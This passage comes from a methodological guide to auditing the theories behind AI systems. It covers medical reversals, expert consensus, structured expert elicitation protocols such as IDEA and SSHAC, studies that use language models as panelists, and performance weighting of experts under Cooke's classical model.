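The features these cases share may not predict the next failure, because the cases are all failures. To find out whether a feature predicts reversal, somebody would have to check how often it also occurs among practices that passed their tests, such as the 138 that Prasad and colleagues counted. Herrera-Perez and colleagues coded each reversal by speciality, country, type of treatment and funder, but not by the evidence that had originally persuaded doctors.

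The missing comparison matters a lot. If 80% of reversed practices and 70% of those that passed had relied on a plausible mechanism without a trial, then learning that a practice had done so would raise its chance of reversal from 40% to only 43%.

A **surrogate outcome** is something easy to measure that stands in for what people care about, as extra heartbeats stood in for death. This sign has the best support because the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on counting cases. A treatment can change the surrogate without improving the real outcome, or while making it worse. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the cancer drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 through a faster process that accepts surrogates, then withdrew the approval in 2011 after trials failed to show that patients lived longer. Every proxy label in an AI system has this weakness, so the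 sign alone cannot separate bad labels from good ones.

All three cases had a plausible mechanism and no trial. Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that doctors adopt many practices on biological plausibility or non-randomised data when a trial would have been possible. However, I know of no comparison with successful practices, and many treatments that work also began as a plausible idea.

**Some errors don't show in ordinary work.** When a patient dies after a heart attack, the doctor can't see that the patient would have lived without the drug. Fire investigators seldom learned the true cause of a fire independently of their own analysis. The support for this sign is mostly logical too, but it is useful because an auditor can easily check it by asking whether anyone on the team can describe how a practitioner would find out about a mistake.

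An accepted theory may go unreversed because nobody has a reason to test it. Industry alone funded 9% of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, although it funded between 35% and 49% of trials registered in the United States from 2006 to 2014. A company gains little from testing something it already sells. The comparison is rough, because the registered trials include many trials of new drugs, which could never have been reversals.

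**A small or uniform group of experts** is the least supported of the five signs in these cases. Fire investigators learned largely from one another, which may be why their mistaken signs of arson lasted so long. But cardiologists and paediatricians, who are numerous and work all over the world, were wrong as well.

### When a consensus is good enough

Reading only about theories that failed can make people too suspicious of accepted ones. The philosopher Peter Vickers argues that some scientific claims will never be overturned, and that people can identify them without examining the evidence. According to *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, a claim qualifies if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and if their community is large, international and diverse. He says that no claim meeting these conditions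 has ever been overturned.

Vickers's best evidence comes from cases where scientists reached a consensus before they had instruments that could test it. They accepted that continents move before satellites could track the movement, and they agreed that benzene is ring-shaped before microscopes could show it. Vickers writes that the instruments confirmed the consensus each time, so an equally strong consensus deserves trust where no instrument can check it.

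One reason to trust a 95% consensus is that scientists gain a reputation by finding fault, so if there were still room for doubt, more than 5% would be expressing it. But scientists also follow crowds. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, points out that Vickers concedes this and in the end relies on the historical record alone. If a 95% consensus could form for social reasons, the record would be much weaker support for trusting the next one.

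Alai therefore looks to risky predictions for a reason connected with truth. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the position of an unknown planet, Neptune, to within one degree. A blind guess would be that close about once in 180 tries. Alai concludes that the hypotheses the astronomers needed had a 179 in 180 chance of being true. This is too strong, because 1 in 180 is the chance that a guess would succeed, not the chance that a successful theory is false, and physicists have since replaced Newton's theory. Still, an auditor can ask whether a theory has correctly predicted something surprising, which is better support for a consensus than the arson signs ever had.

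The diversity condition has drawn the most criticism. Late nineteenth-century physicists agreed on much that relativity and quantum mechanics later overturned, which looks like a counterexample. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three critics, answers that those physicists were a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries and so fail the condition. He adds that he can make the condition as strict as he likes, because meeting it is sufficient for a claim to be safe, not necessary. This is consistent, but a record with no failures is less impressive if the person keeping it can tighten the condition whenever a failure turns up, and a stricter condition also covers fewer claims.

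The peanut advice and the heart drugs don't refute Vickers, since no survey shows that 95% of the relevant specialists called either theory a fact. The bigger limitation for auditors is that Vickers defends carefully worded statements such as "smoking causes cancer", which stay true however the details turn out, while developers need the details. "Sicker patients cost more on average" might pass his test, but using cost as a label for health need requires the much stronger claim that patients who cost the same are equally sick. Other theories fall short of 95%, as the theory of universal emotional signals did in Ekman's survey. The test is most useful for removing claims from the audit list. Where no survey exists, Vickers suggests a rough substitute, checking whether specialists still debate the claim at their conferences.

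### Why a few dissenters can help

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that, for an outsider, 100% agreement among experts is often weaker evidence for a theory than 95% agreement. Experts make mistakes, so if they judge a theory independently, a few will usually reject it even when it is true. If they are copying the majority, nearly everyone will agree whether it is true or not. Complete agreement is therefore a reason to suspect copying. Experiments on conformity support this, since people conform much less once anyone dissents from the majority.

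In Dellsén's example there are 100 experts, and the outsider already knows that 51 accept the theory. The outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that the other 49 simply follow the majority. Otherwise, each of them judges independently and has a 90% chance of being right. If the theory is true, the chance that all 49 independently accept it is

0.9^49 ≈ 0.006

The chance that exactly 44 accept it, making 95 in all, is about 0.18. In the example, the theory is best supported when 95 experts agree, and agreement by all 100 supports it about as much as agreement by 86.

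How much this matters depends on how often copying would produce each number of acceptances. Suppose copying produces complete agreement, 100 acceptances, half the time and exactly 95 acceptances one time in 50, and that the outsider starts out undecided about the theory. Then 95 acceptances should make the outsider about 99.9% confident that the theory is true, but 100 should make the outsider only 68% confident, because complete agreement raises the probability of copying from 1% to 64%.

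Dellsén limits the argument to theories that experts could plausibly get wrong, so unanimity that the Earth is round is not a reason for doubt. The argument also applies only to outsiders who know nothing except how many experts accept the theory. An auditor can learn more by asking the experts how they reached their views, and whether they tested the theory themselves or learned it from a teacher. The dissent must also be sincere. If a tobacco company pays three scientists to disagree, their disagreement is not evidence of whether the other 97 thought for themselves.

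If the register lists no rivals to a theory, the auditor should find out whether anyone in the field could object without damaging their career. A handful of dissenters is no reason to raise a theory's rating, but a 60–40 split in the profession may be, and nothing in Dellsén's argument makes such a split reassuring.

### An assumption with its name on it

Specialists in theoretical computer science openly build on claims they can't prove. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. A formula with n variables has 2^n combinations of true and false to try. If ETH is correct, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. For some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas.

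Most specialists believed it. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down why around 2024 and published the note in 2026 as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and that he thought none existed. He gave much the same reasons for two other hypotheses, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero (3SUM) and one about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP).

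All three turned out to be false in October 2026. An AI model at OpenAI and an internal Claude model both refuted ETH, as described in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Anthropic's AI also found the faster methods for the other two problems, which Josh Alman and Williams (2026) set out in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Another of Gasarch's favourite assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. Years of failed attempts to disprove the three false ones had been weaker evidence than they seemed, probably because the people who tried had similar training and tools.

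ETH is not a counterexample to Vickers, because the specialists never called it a fact. An Institute for Advanced Study talk, *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, had presented it as an open question with consequences whether it was true or false. Researchers had also stated results that depended on it in the form "If ETH is true then...", so when ETH was refuted, anyone could see at once that these results had lost their support. Lance Fortnow lists such results in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One says that checking every group of k points is essentially the best way to find k points in a network that are all connected to one another. As Fortnow points out, losing its support doesn't make this result false. The proof that it follows from ETH is still correct, and the result itself is an open question again.

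Williams also refuted several other hypotheses, using links to 3SUM and APSP that researchers had already proved. Gasarch had counted 15 to 20 problems tied to 3SUM so closely that a substantially faster method for one gives a faster method for all of them.

In the register's last column, an auditor should record whether each design choice would merely lose its justification if the theory failed, or would become wrong. If spending turned out not to track need, a hospital's decision to use 150 inputs would need a new justification, but its automatic cut-off on the spending score would be selecting the wrong patients. No one had written "if spending tracks need, this score ranks patients by need" on the patient-ranking tool, so its users had no warning of what depended on the theory.

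Refuting a theory can also make no practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so nobody who schedules trains or checks circuits had to change anything.

### A rating for the register

Doubt and importance therefore need separate entries. The scale below covers only doubt.

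| Rating | When to give it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, settled | Nearly everyone in a large and varied field would state it as fact, and evidence that doesn't rely on the theory agrees | Smoking causes cancer |
| 1, tested | Good tests measured the outcome that matters, in people like the system's users, and supported it | Eating peanut early lowers high-risk infants' chance of a peanut allergy |
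| 2, accepted but untested | Specialists agree, but on the strength of a mechanism, a surrogate or custom | Clinicians already refer patients with back pain to the treatment that suits them best |
| 3, disputed | Qualified specialists defend a rival, or good tests conflict | Users who forget that a chatbot is an AI come to rely on it too much |
| 4, contradicted | A direct test went against it | Patients who cost the same are equally ill |

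Each rating applies to a claim as it is used in a particular case. The peanut result is rated 1 for babies like those in the trial, but a developer who applied it to babies with no special risk would have to justify giving it the same rating. Theories about how children learn to read, which specialists have disputed for decades, should mostly be rated 3.

The warning signs are too weakly supported to change a rating, but the auditor can use them to choose which theories rated 2 to investigate first. A theory that relies on a surrogate, in a job where mistakes stay hidden, should come before one whose failures somebody would notice within a week. The auditor should then spend time on theories rated 2 or above whose failure would change what the system does, while a theory that affects no decision can wait even if it is rated 4.

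The hardest line to draw is between 2 and 3. Specialists who doubt a standard practice may never have published their doubts, so the only way to find out is to ask them. If they haven't published, a literature search will make a disputed theory look accepted.

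## Eliciting expert judgment so that disagreement shows

If an auditor asks a meeting of specialists a vague question about their doubts, they interpret it differently, the first confident speaker sways the rest, and the minutes record an agreement that some of them never shared. *Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, with their uncertainty, and combining them. Most versions are designed to give a decision-maker one usable answer, but an auditor mainly wants to know where the experts disagree and why, so the choice of version matters.

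These elicitation methods all follow much the same order. The auditor turns the theory into questions about observable quantities, recruits a panel, gives everyone the same evidence and collects private estimates with reasons. The panel then discusses the estimates, each member revises them in private, and the auditor reports the spread.

### Questions that separate the rivals

According to one disputed theory, users who forget that a chatbot is an AI come to rely on it too much. Developers who accept this theory make the chatbot remind users that it is an AI. Some clinicians would object that a distressed person may find the reminders cold and leave the conversation without seeking help from anyone.

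A bad question is "Is it safer for a chatbot to remind users that it is an AI?" One expert will think of suicide and another of loneliness, and both have to decide for themselves how to trade one harm against another. A better question describes an experiment that somebody could run:

> A company randomly assigns 2,000 adults who tell its chatbot that they feel low. For 1,000 of them, the chatbot states in every conversation that it is an AI. For the other 1,000, it says so only if asked. Assume that everyone answers a survey 30 days later. In each group, how many will say they have talked to a doctor, a therapist or a crisis line since the start?

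A second question should cover what the other school worries about, such as how many people in each group will use the chatbot for over an hour a day in the fourth week. Before sending the questions out, the auditor should get rough answers from one advocate of each school. If their answers to a question match, either the question misses the dispute or the dispute is about values. For example, both schools might expect reminders to reduce both heavy use and help-seeking and disagree only about which matters more, which clinicians' estimates can't settle.

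Small gaps in a question's wording can lead experts to answer it under different assumptions. In Murray, Papadatos and colleagues' *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest security puzzle the model could solve. The experts asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had managed it once. Some made different assumptions about these details, and the researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

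### Choosing the panel

The auditor can use the column of rivals in the assumption register to identify which schools to invite. It helps to ask members of each school who argues its case best, because an outsider can easily pick a weak advocate.

In *What Makes an Expert?* (2024), Mark Díaz and Angela Smith reviewed 112 papers that described experts' part in developing machine learning systems. Many never defined "expert", and researchers rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification. They tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, for example by having them label data, which gives an expert little chance to object to the labels themselves. On the question of reminders, a panel of psychiatry professors would include no one who answers calls on a crisis line and no one who has relied on a chatbot during a bad month.

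Most people an auditor invites will probably say no. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. If sceptics of a theory also think the exercise is a waste of time, they will be the ones to decline, and the panel will look more united than the field. The auditor should therefore record who refused and which school of thought they belong to.

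The auditor picks the members of a panel built this way, so measuring how common each view is in the profession requires a separate survey. Three of six members might reject a theory that few specialists reject, or one that most do.

### Two rounds of private estimates

Each expert receives the same briefing, which an advocate of each school should check for fairness, and then answers alone. In one protocol, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts answer a question in four steps, giving the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest.

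Suppose an expert thinks that between 150 and 300 of the 1,000 people who get reminders will seek help, with a best guess of 200 and 60% confidence in the range. To compare this with other answers, the analyst stretches every range to the same confidence level, say 90%, by multiplying the distances from the best guess by 90/60 = 1.5:

200 − 1.5 × 50 = 125

200 + 1.5 × 100 = 350

A colleague who gave 125 to 350 with 90% confidence was reporting roughly the same uncertainty, although the two answers looked different. The stretching is crude, and it takes the stated confidence at face value even though experts tend to be overconfident.

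The members then see one another's answers, preferably without names, and discuss them. The facilitator asks those with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning, and checks whether anyone understood the question differently. After that, everyone answers again in private.

The auditor should keep both sets of answers and ask for a reason for every change, because an expert may have changed an estimate after hearing of an unfamiliar trial, or may only have given in after noticing that everyone else's was lower. The report should show each school's final estimates, the reasons for them, and the evidence that its members say would change their minds. It can also include an average, but only alongside the separate estimates.

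### What each protocol does with disagreement

The best-known protocol is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The Sheffield framework, SHELF, is common in statistics and drug development. SSHAC comes from work on earthquake safety at nuclear plants.

| Protocol | After the first private estimates | What happens to disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary and the experts revise, often several times | It tends to shrink, since each round shows outliers how far they are from the rest |
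| SHELF | The experts meet and a facilitator helps them agree on one probability distribution | It widens the agreed distribution, which no longer shows who believed what |
| IDEA | The experts discuss the estimates and revise them privately | It survives in the second estimates until an analyst averages them |
| SSHAC | Advocates of rival models argue before a team that builds a combined model | Each defensible rival becomes a branch with a stated weight |

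In SHELF, the group judges what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. Members can accept the result without giving up their own opinions. The result is convenient for a developer who needs one prior, but an auditor would have to go back to the individual estimates to find the dispute. IDEA suits an auditor better because the experts are meant to use discussion to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, and they don't have to reach consensus. A fifth approach, Cooke's method, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

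IDEA works well when experts agree on how something works but disagree about one value, such as the share of patients who respond to a drug. It works less well when they disagree about how the thing works. Suppose one clinician thinks that reminders prompt people to turn to others, so that 40 more in every 1,000 seek help, while another thinks that reminders drive people away, so that 60 fewer do. The average is 10 fewer, which neither clinician expects. For such disputes, the auditor needs something like SSHAC.

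### SSHAC, a procedure for rival scientific models

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their results differed significantly, and so did the judgments of individual experts within each study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In 1997 the committee published a procedure that is now called SSHAC too. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current version.

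The procedure separates jobs that ordinary panels mix. *Resource experts* present data and its limitations impartially. *Proponents* argue for a particular model and defend it under questioning. *Evaluators* question both groups and judge the strength of each model. The evaluators then become *integrators*, who combine what survives this evaluation into one overall model and take responsibility for it. An evaluator may act as a proponent for a session, as long as everyone present knows about the switch and the evaluator returns to being impartial afterwards. According to the NRC, people in this position have been willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and some have recommended against using those models.

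The integrators aim to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. The NRC's earlier guide, *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), has a section on the centre, body and range of the "informed technical community", which readers could take to mean counting how many experts hold each view. The newer phrase focuses on what the evidence can support. Under it, integrators may leave out a proponent's model if they document why, and they must not give a model they consider indefensible a small weight just to look inclusive.

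This gives the integrators a lot of power over minority schools. The main check is a *participatory review* panel, which follows the project from the first plan to the final report instead of reading a finished draft. Its members judge whether the team considered every relevant model and justified what it included, what it excluded and the weights it chose, not whether they agree with the resulting model. They report their conclusion in a closing letter.

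The procedure has four levels. All require defined roles, an objective evaluation, integration, full documentation and participatory review.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About two people | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts them one by one | Two or more |
| 3 | Five or more people for each part of the model, who agree on one version | Workshops | Four to seven |
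| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, for each part, each with its own version | Workshops | Four to seven |

Levels 3 and 4 both have at least three workshops: one on the data, one where proponents debate their models, and one where the reviewers challenge a preliminary version. At Level 4, a facilitator combines the experts' separate versions, often with equal weights. The NRC considers the two levels equally reassuring, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear plants because it is less burdensome. An auditor might still prefer Level 4 for a bitter dispute, because the separate versions show what each expert would have done alone.

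#### How a logic tree works

A *logic tree* is the integrators' combined model. Each fork is an unresolved question, and each branch is a possible answer, weighted by the probability the integrators give it. In a small invented tree for the chatbot reminders, the first fork is what reminders do, and the second is whether the effect lasts all month or mostly fades after a week.

| What reminders do | How long it lasts | Weight | Change in people seeking help, per 1,000 |
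| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt people to turn to others (0.5) | All month (0.6) | 0.30 | +40 |
| Prompt people to turn to others (0.5) | Fades (0.4) | 0.20 | +10 |
| Drive people away (0.3) | All month (0.6) | 0.18 | −60 |
| Drive people away (0.3) | Fades (0.4) | 0.12 | −15 |
| Nothing (0.2) | – | 0.20 | 0 |

The weighted average is

0.30 × 40 + 0.20 × 10 − 0.18 × 60 − 0.12 × 15 = 1.4

A developer who saw only this number would conclude that reminders hardly matter. The full tree gives a 50% chance that they help and a 30% chance that they do harm, possibly a lot.

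The tree also shows which question to investigate first. If a study established what reminders do, the expected change would become +28, −42 or 0. If it established only how long the effect lasts, the expected change would be 2 or 0.5, so nobody would have reason to act differently. The NRC recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis at several stages, so that experts spend their time on the forks that matter.

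#### Keeping the answer out of the experts' minds

People tend to stick too closely to the first number they see, a bias called anchoring. The NRC therefore advises analysts to present early results only in relative terms, so that evaluators can see which forks matter without learning what hazard the model implies. The equivalent in an AI audit is to keep the panel from learning which answer would delay the product. The NRC also suggests that teams not write up their preliminary models in detail, since people become reluctant to change what they have worked hard on.

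The NRC also states that making experts aware of such biases is the most effective remedy. This is doubtful, because experiments have generally found that warnings alone do little to reduce overconfidence. The sessions in which experts must defend their models probably help more.

#### Cost and criticism

The guidelines give no prices, but the biggest jump in time and money is between Levels 2 and 3. At the higher levels, a manager must spend at least half their working time on the project, and the team holds several formal meetings besides the workshops.

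A more basic problem, which the NRC acknowledges, is that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the defensible range. Confidence therefore rests on the team having followed the procedure and on the endorsement of reviewers, who come from the same specialist field as the people they review. The NRC also based its revision largely on interviews with practitioners, many of whom had worked on such studies, so its favourable account of the workshops comes mostly from insiders.

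The best-known outside criticism concerns a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear sites. In 2005 Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of the plants, argued that the study's earthquake hazard estimates were implausibly high and that the procedure had added one expert's uncertainty to another's. Several scientists who had worked on the study published a reply rejecting his reasoning. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, and such earthquakes are too rare for observation to settle the dispute soon.

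AI developers, by contrast, can often observe the outcome within weeks or months, so they seldom need a Level 3 study before running a test. A Level 2 study is a realistic model for an audit. Two or three people build the tree, two others review it from the start, and the team interviews a proponent of each school. The NRC requires the team to get each outside expert's written confirmation that its record of the interview is accurate, which is an easy way to stop an auditor from misrepresenting a minority view. The NRC also reports that paying these experts helps keep them involved to the end.

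### Expert panels on AI and cybercrime

The two cybersecurity studies are among the first uses of structured elicitation on AI risk. Both used IDEA and tried to estimate real crime from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

The first was a two-hour pilot using Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. The researchers told the experts to assume that criminals had a 25% chance of developing working malware without AI. For each of five puzzles, the experts then estimated what that chance would be if the criminals had an AI model and that puzzle was the hardest it could solve. They worked in two separate discussion groups and had fifteen minutes per puzzle. Of the 20 people invited, seven stayed to answer all five questions, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misreading.

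The researchers published the individual answers, so anyone can see how the discussion affected them. These are the estimates for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 55%, 40%, 60% | 35%, 32% |
| After discussion | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

The experts within each group drew closer together, while the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25. The average of all five final answers is 48%, a figure that none of them gave. If the researchers had run only Group A, they would have reported near-agreement on about 58%.

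The groups had settled on different theories. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than puzzles, so solving puzzles proves little. Group B's objection is about construct validity, so adding more puzzles would not resolve it. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring directly how much AI helps people with realistic tasks. With three people in one group and two in the other, the data cannot show whether the experts arrived with these theories or persuaded one another during the discussion.

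The second study covered a whole ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In each round, each of the nine experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate had four numbers, so every expert gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. Fatigue or inattention may explain some odd answers. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for one quantity at every level of ability.

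The experts' estimates of counts, such as the number of criminals who would attempt an attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they thought a rational person would on learning that peers disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The researchers suggest that some experts may be over- or underconfident. A confident outlier may also know something the others don't, so an auditor has reason to call that person.

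### Language models as panel members

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explored using language models as estimators because few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. Another reason is that human panels are expensive and slow. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole procedure with language models. They gave one model five roles, such as a malware engineer and a compliance officer, and had another instance summarise the answers between rounds. Repeating the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

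The researchers first tested the models on questions with known answers. A panel saw how well various AI agents had done on a security benchmark and estimated the score of an agent that had been left out. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Across models and benchmarks, their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

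These are good results for filling in a number from supplied evidence, but the comparisons with human panels are less reassuring for finding disagreement. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points across the five puzzles, while the two human groups differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points. An auditor relying on GPT-5.1 would mostly have gotten Group A's view and missed the other group's.

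Giving a model different roles doesn't create different schools of thought. In the first round on the ransomware questions, answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles played by the same model and 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the models saw a summary of the panel's answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five copies of a generic forecaster moved the malware estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

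The models can also make the same mistake together. One ransomware question was about the average ransom. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated the average among paying victims, as the researchers had intended. In both the GPT-5.1 and the Opus panel, four of the five members instead started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all victims. The question was ambiguous and this reading was defensible, but eight of the ten model "experts", which came from two companies, shared it.

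The feedback then made things worse. The one Opus panellist who had started from $550,000 was told that its estimate was unusually high and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had interpreted the question differently. The Opus panel's written reasons did not mention the calculation, which Lorenz and Fritz found only by reading the models' reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer. When they reworded the question, every panellist's estimate for the lowest level of AI ability was within 6% of $550,000.

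Humans misread questions too, as the pilot showed. But people with different training are less likely than language models to misread a question in the same way, because the models learn from much the same text. This fits Zou and Liu's finding that models from two companies made almost the same errors when they proposed priors.

On open-ended quantities, the answer can depend heavily on which model an auditor uses. The ransomware study assumed a baseline of ten criminal groups with no AI. For the most capable AI, the median final estimate was 30 groups from the human experts, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. In the original study, Murray and colleagues had used a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose estimates of such quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may interpret questions more accurately, but that would not make them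 independent of one another.

An auditor can still use AI models to test a questionnaire before any expert sees it. If models from several companies interpret a question differently, the auditor can fix the wording for a few dollars. Models can also draft the case for each school of thought, which a member of that school should then correct. If an auditor includes the models' estimates in the results, each company's model should count as at most one panellist and appear on a separate line from the humans. A minority school's seat should stay empty until a real member of that school agrees to fill it.

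## Weighting experts and rival theories

Once a panel has given its final estimates, the auditor must decide how much weight to give each one. Reputation is a poor guide. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman point out that highly regarded experts are routinely no better than novices at making judgements.

The auditor can weight all experts equally or use *performance weighting*, which gives more influence to experts who score better on seed questions. The best-known form is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Cooke designed it for uncertain numbers, such as the failure rate of a valve, and it works less well for rival theories.

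### How the classical model scores experts

Each expert answers every question by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Suppose an expert estimates the share of patients who respond to a drug and answers 15%, 30% and 50%. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 15%, a 45% chance that it is between 15% and 30%, a 45% chance that it is between 30% and 50%, and a 5% chance that it is above 50%. The experts use this format for both the seed questions and the questions that the auditor needs answered.

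The first score, *statistical accuracy*, measures whether the true values fall into the four intervals about as often as the expert claimed. Let p be the claimed shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), s the actual shares and N the number of seeds. The analyst calculates

2N · I(s, p), where I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

I is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for comparing observed counts in four categories with expected counts. The score is a p-value, the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would show a mismatch at least this large.

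The second score, *information*, rewards narrow ranges. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers the true value and every expert's answers, and widens it by 10% at both ends. If rₖ is the share of this range that interval k takes up, the expert's information on that question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

and the analyst averages the result over all the seeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 earn 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 earn 1.15, so halving a range roughly doubles the score.

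An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their accuracy score is below a cut-off. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' whole distributions. To choose the cut-off, the analyst usually tries each expert's accuracy score, scores each resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores highest.

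Here are two experts who have answered ten seeds.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| I(s, p) | 0.0444 | 0.7507 |
| 2N·I | 0.89 | 15.01 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy × information | 1.0 | 0.0036 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99.6% | 0.4% |

For expert A, the calculation of I is

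2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

Expert B's ranges were narrower, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only one should have. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get no weight. Narrow ranges rarely make up for poor accuracy, because accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores vary much less. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, found that the information scores of 322 experts all lay between 0.25 and 3.81.

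With ten seeds, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half of one true value to fall below the 5th percentile. Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten seeds except for four medians. One expert's four medians were exactly right, but that expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. This happened because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, which made the first expert's intervals look unbalanced. Hanea and Nane advise treating the score as a rough indication, but the weights depend on its exact value.

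### Why averaging percentiles misleads

The classical model averages the experts' distributions, but many analysts average their percentiles instead because it is easier. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows how this can go wrong with an example of two experts. One is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the other is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and includes nothing that either thought likely.

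Averaging the two experts' distributions gives a 90% range from just above 0 to just below 11, with one hump at each end. If the analyst fills in the tails as the classical model does, the probability of a value between 5 and 6 is less than 0.5%. But the median is still 5.5, so the auditor has to show the whole curve, or readers will remember a figure that both experts reject.

The method used to combine experts' estimates can change the result. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance. A few very high guesses can pull up an average of medians, but they only lengthen the upper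 tail of a combined distribution.

### The evidence for performance weights

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, which is the main reason to doubt that all of them should be given equal weight.

The researchers set the performance weights using 80% of each study's seeds, then scored the performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible 80/20 split and averaged the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in five million times.

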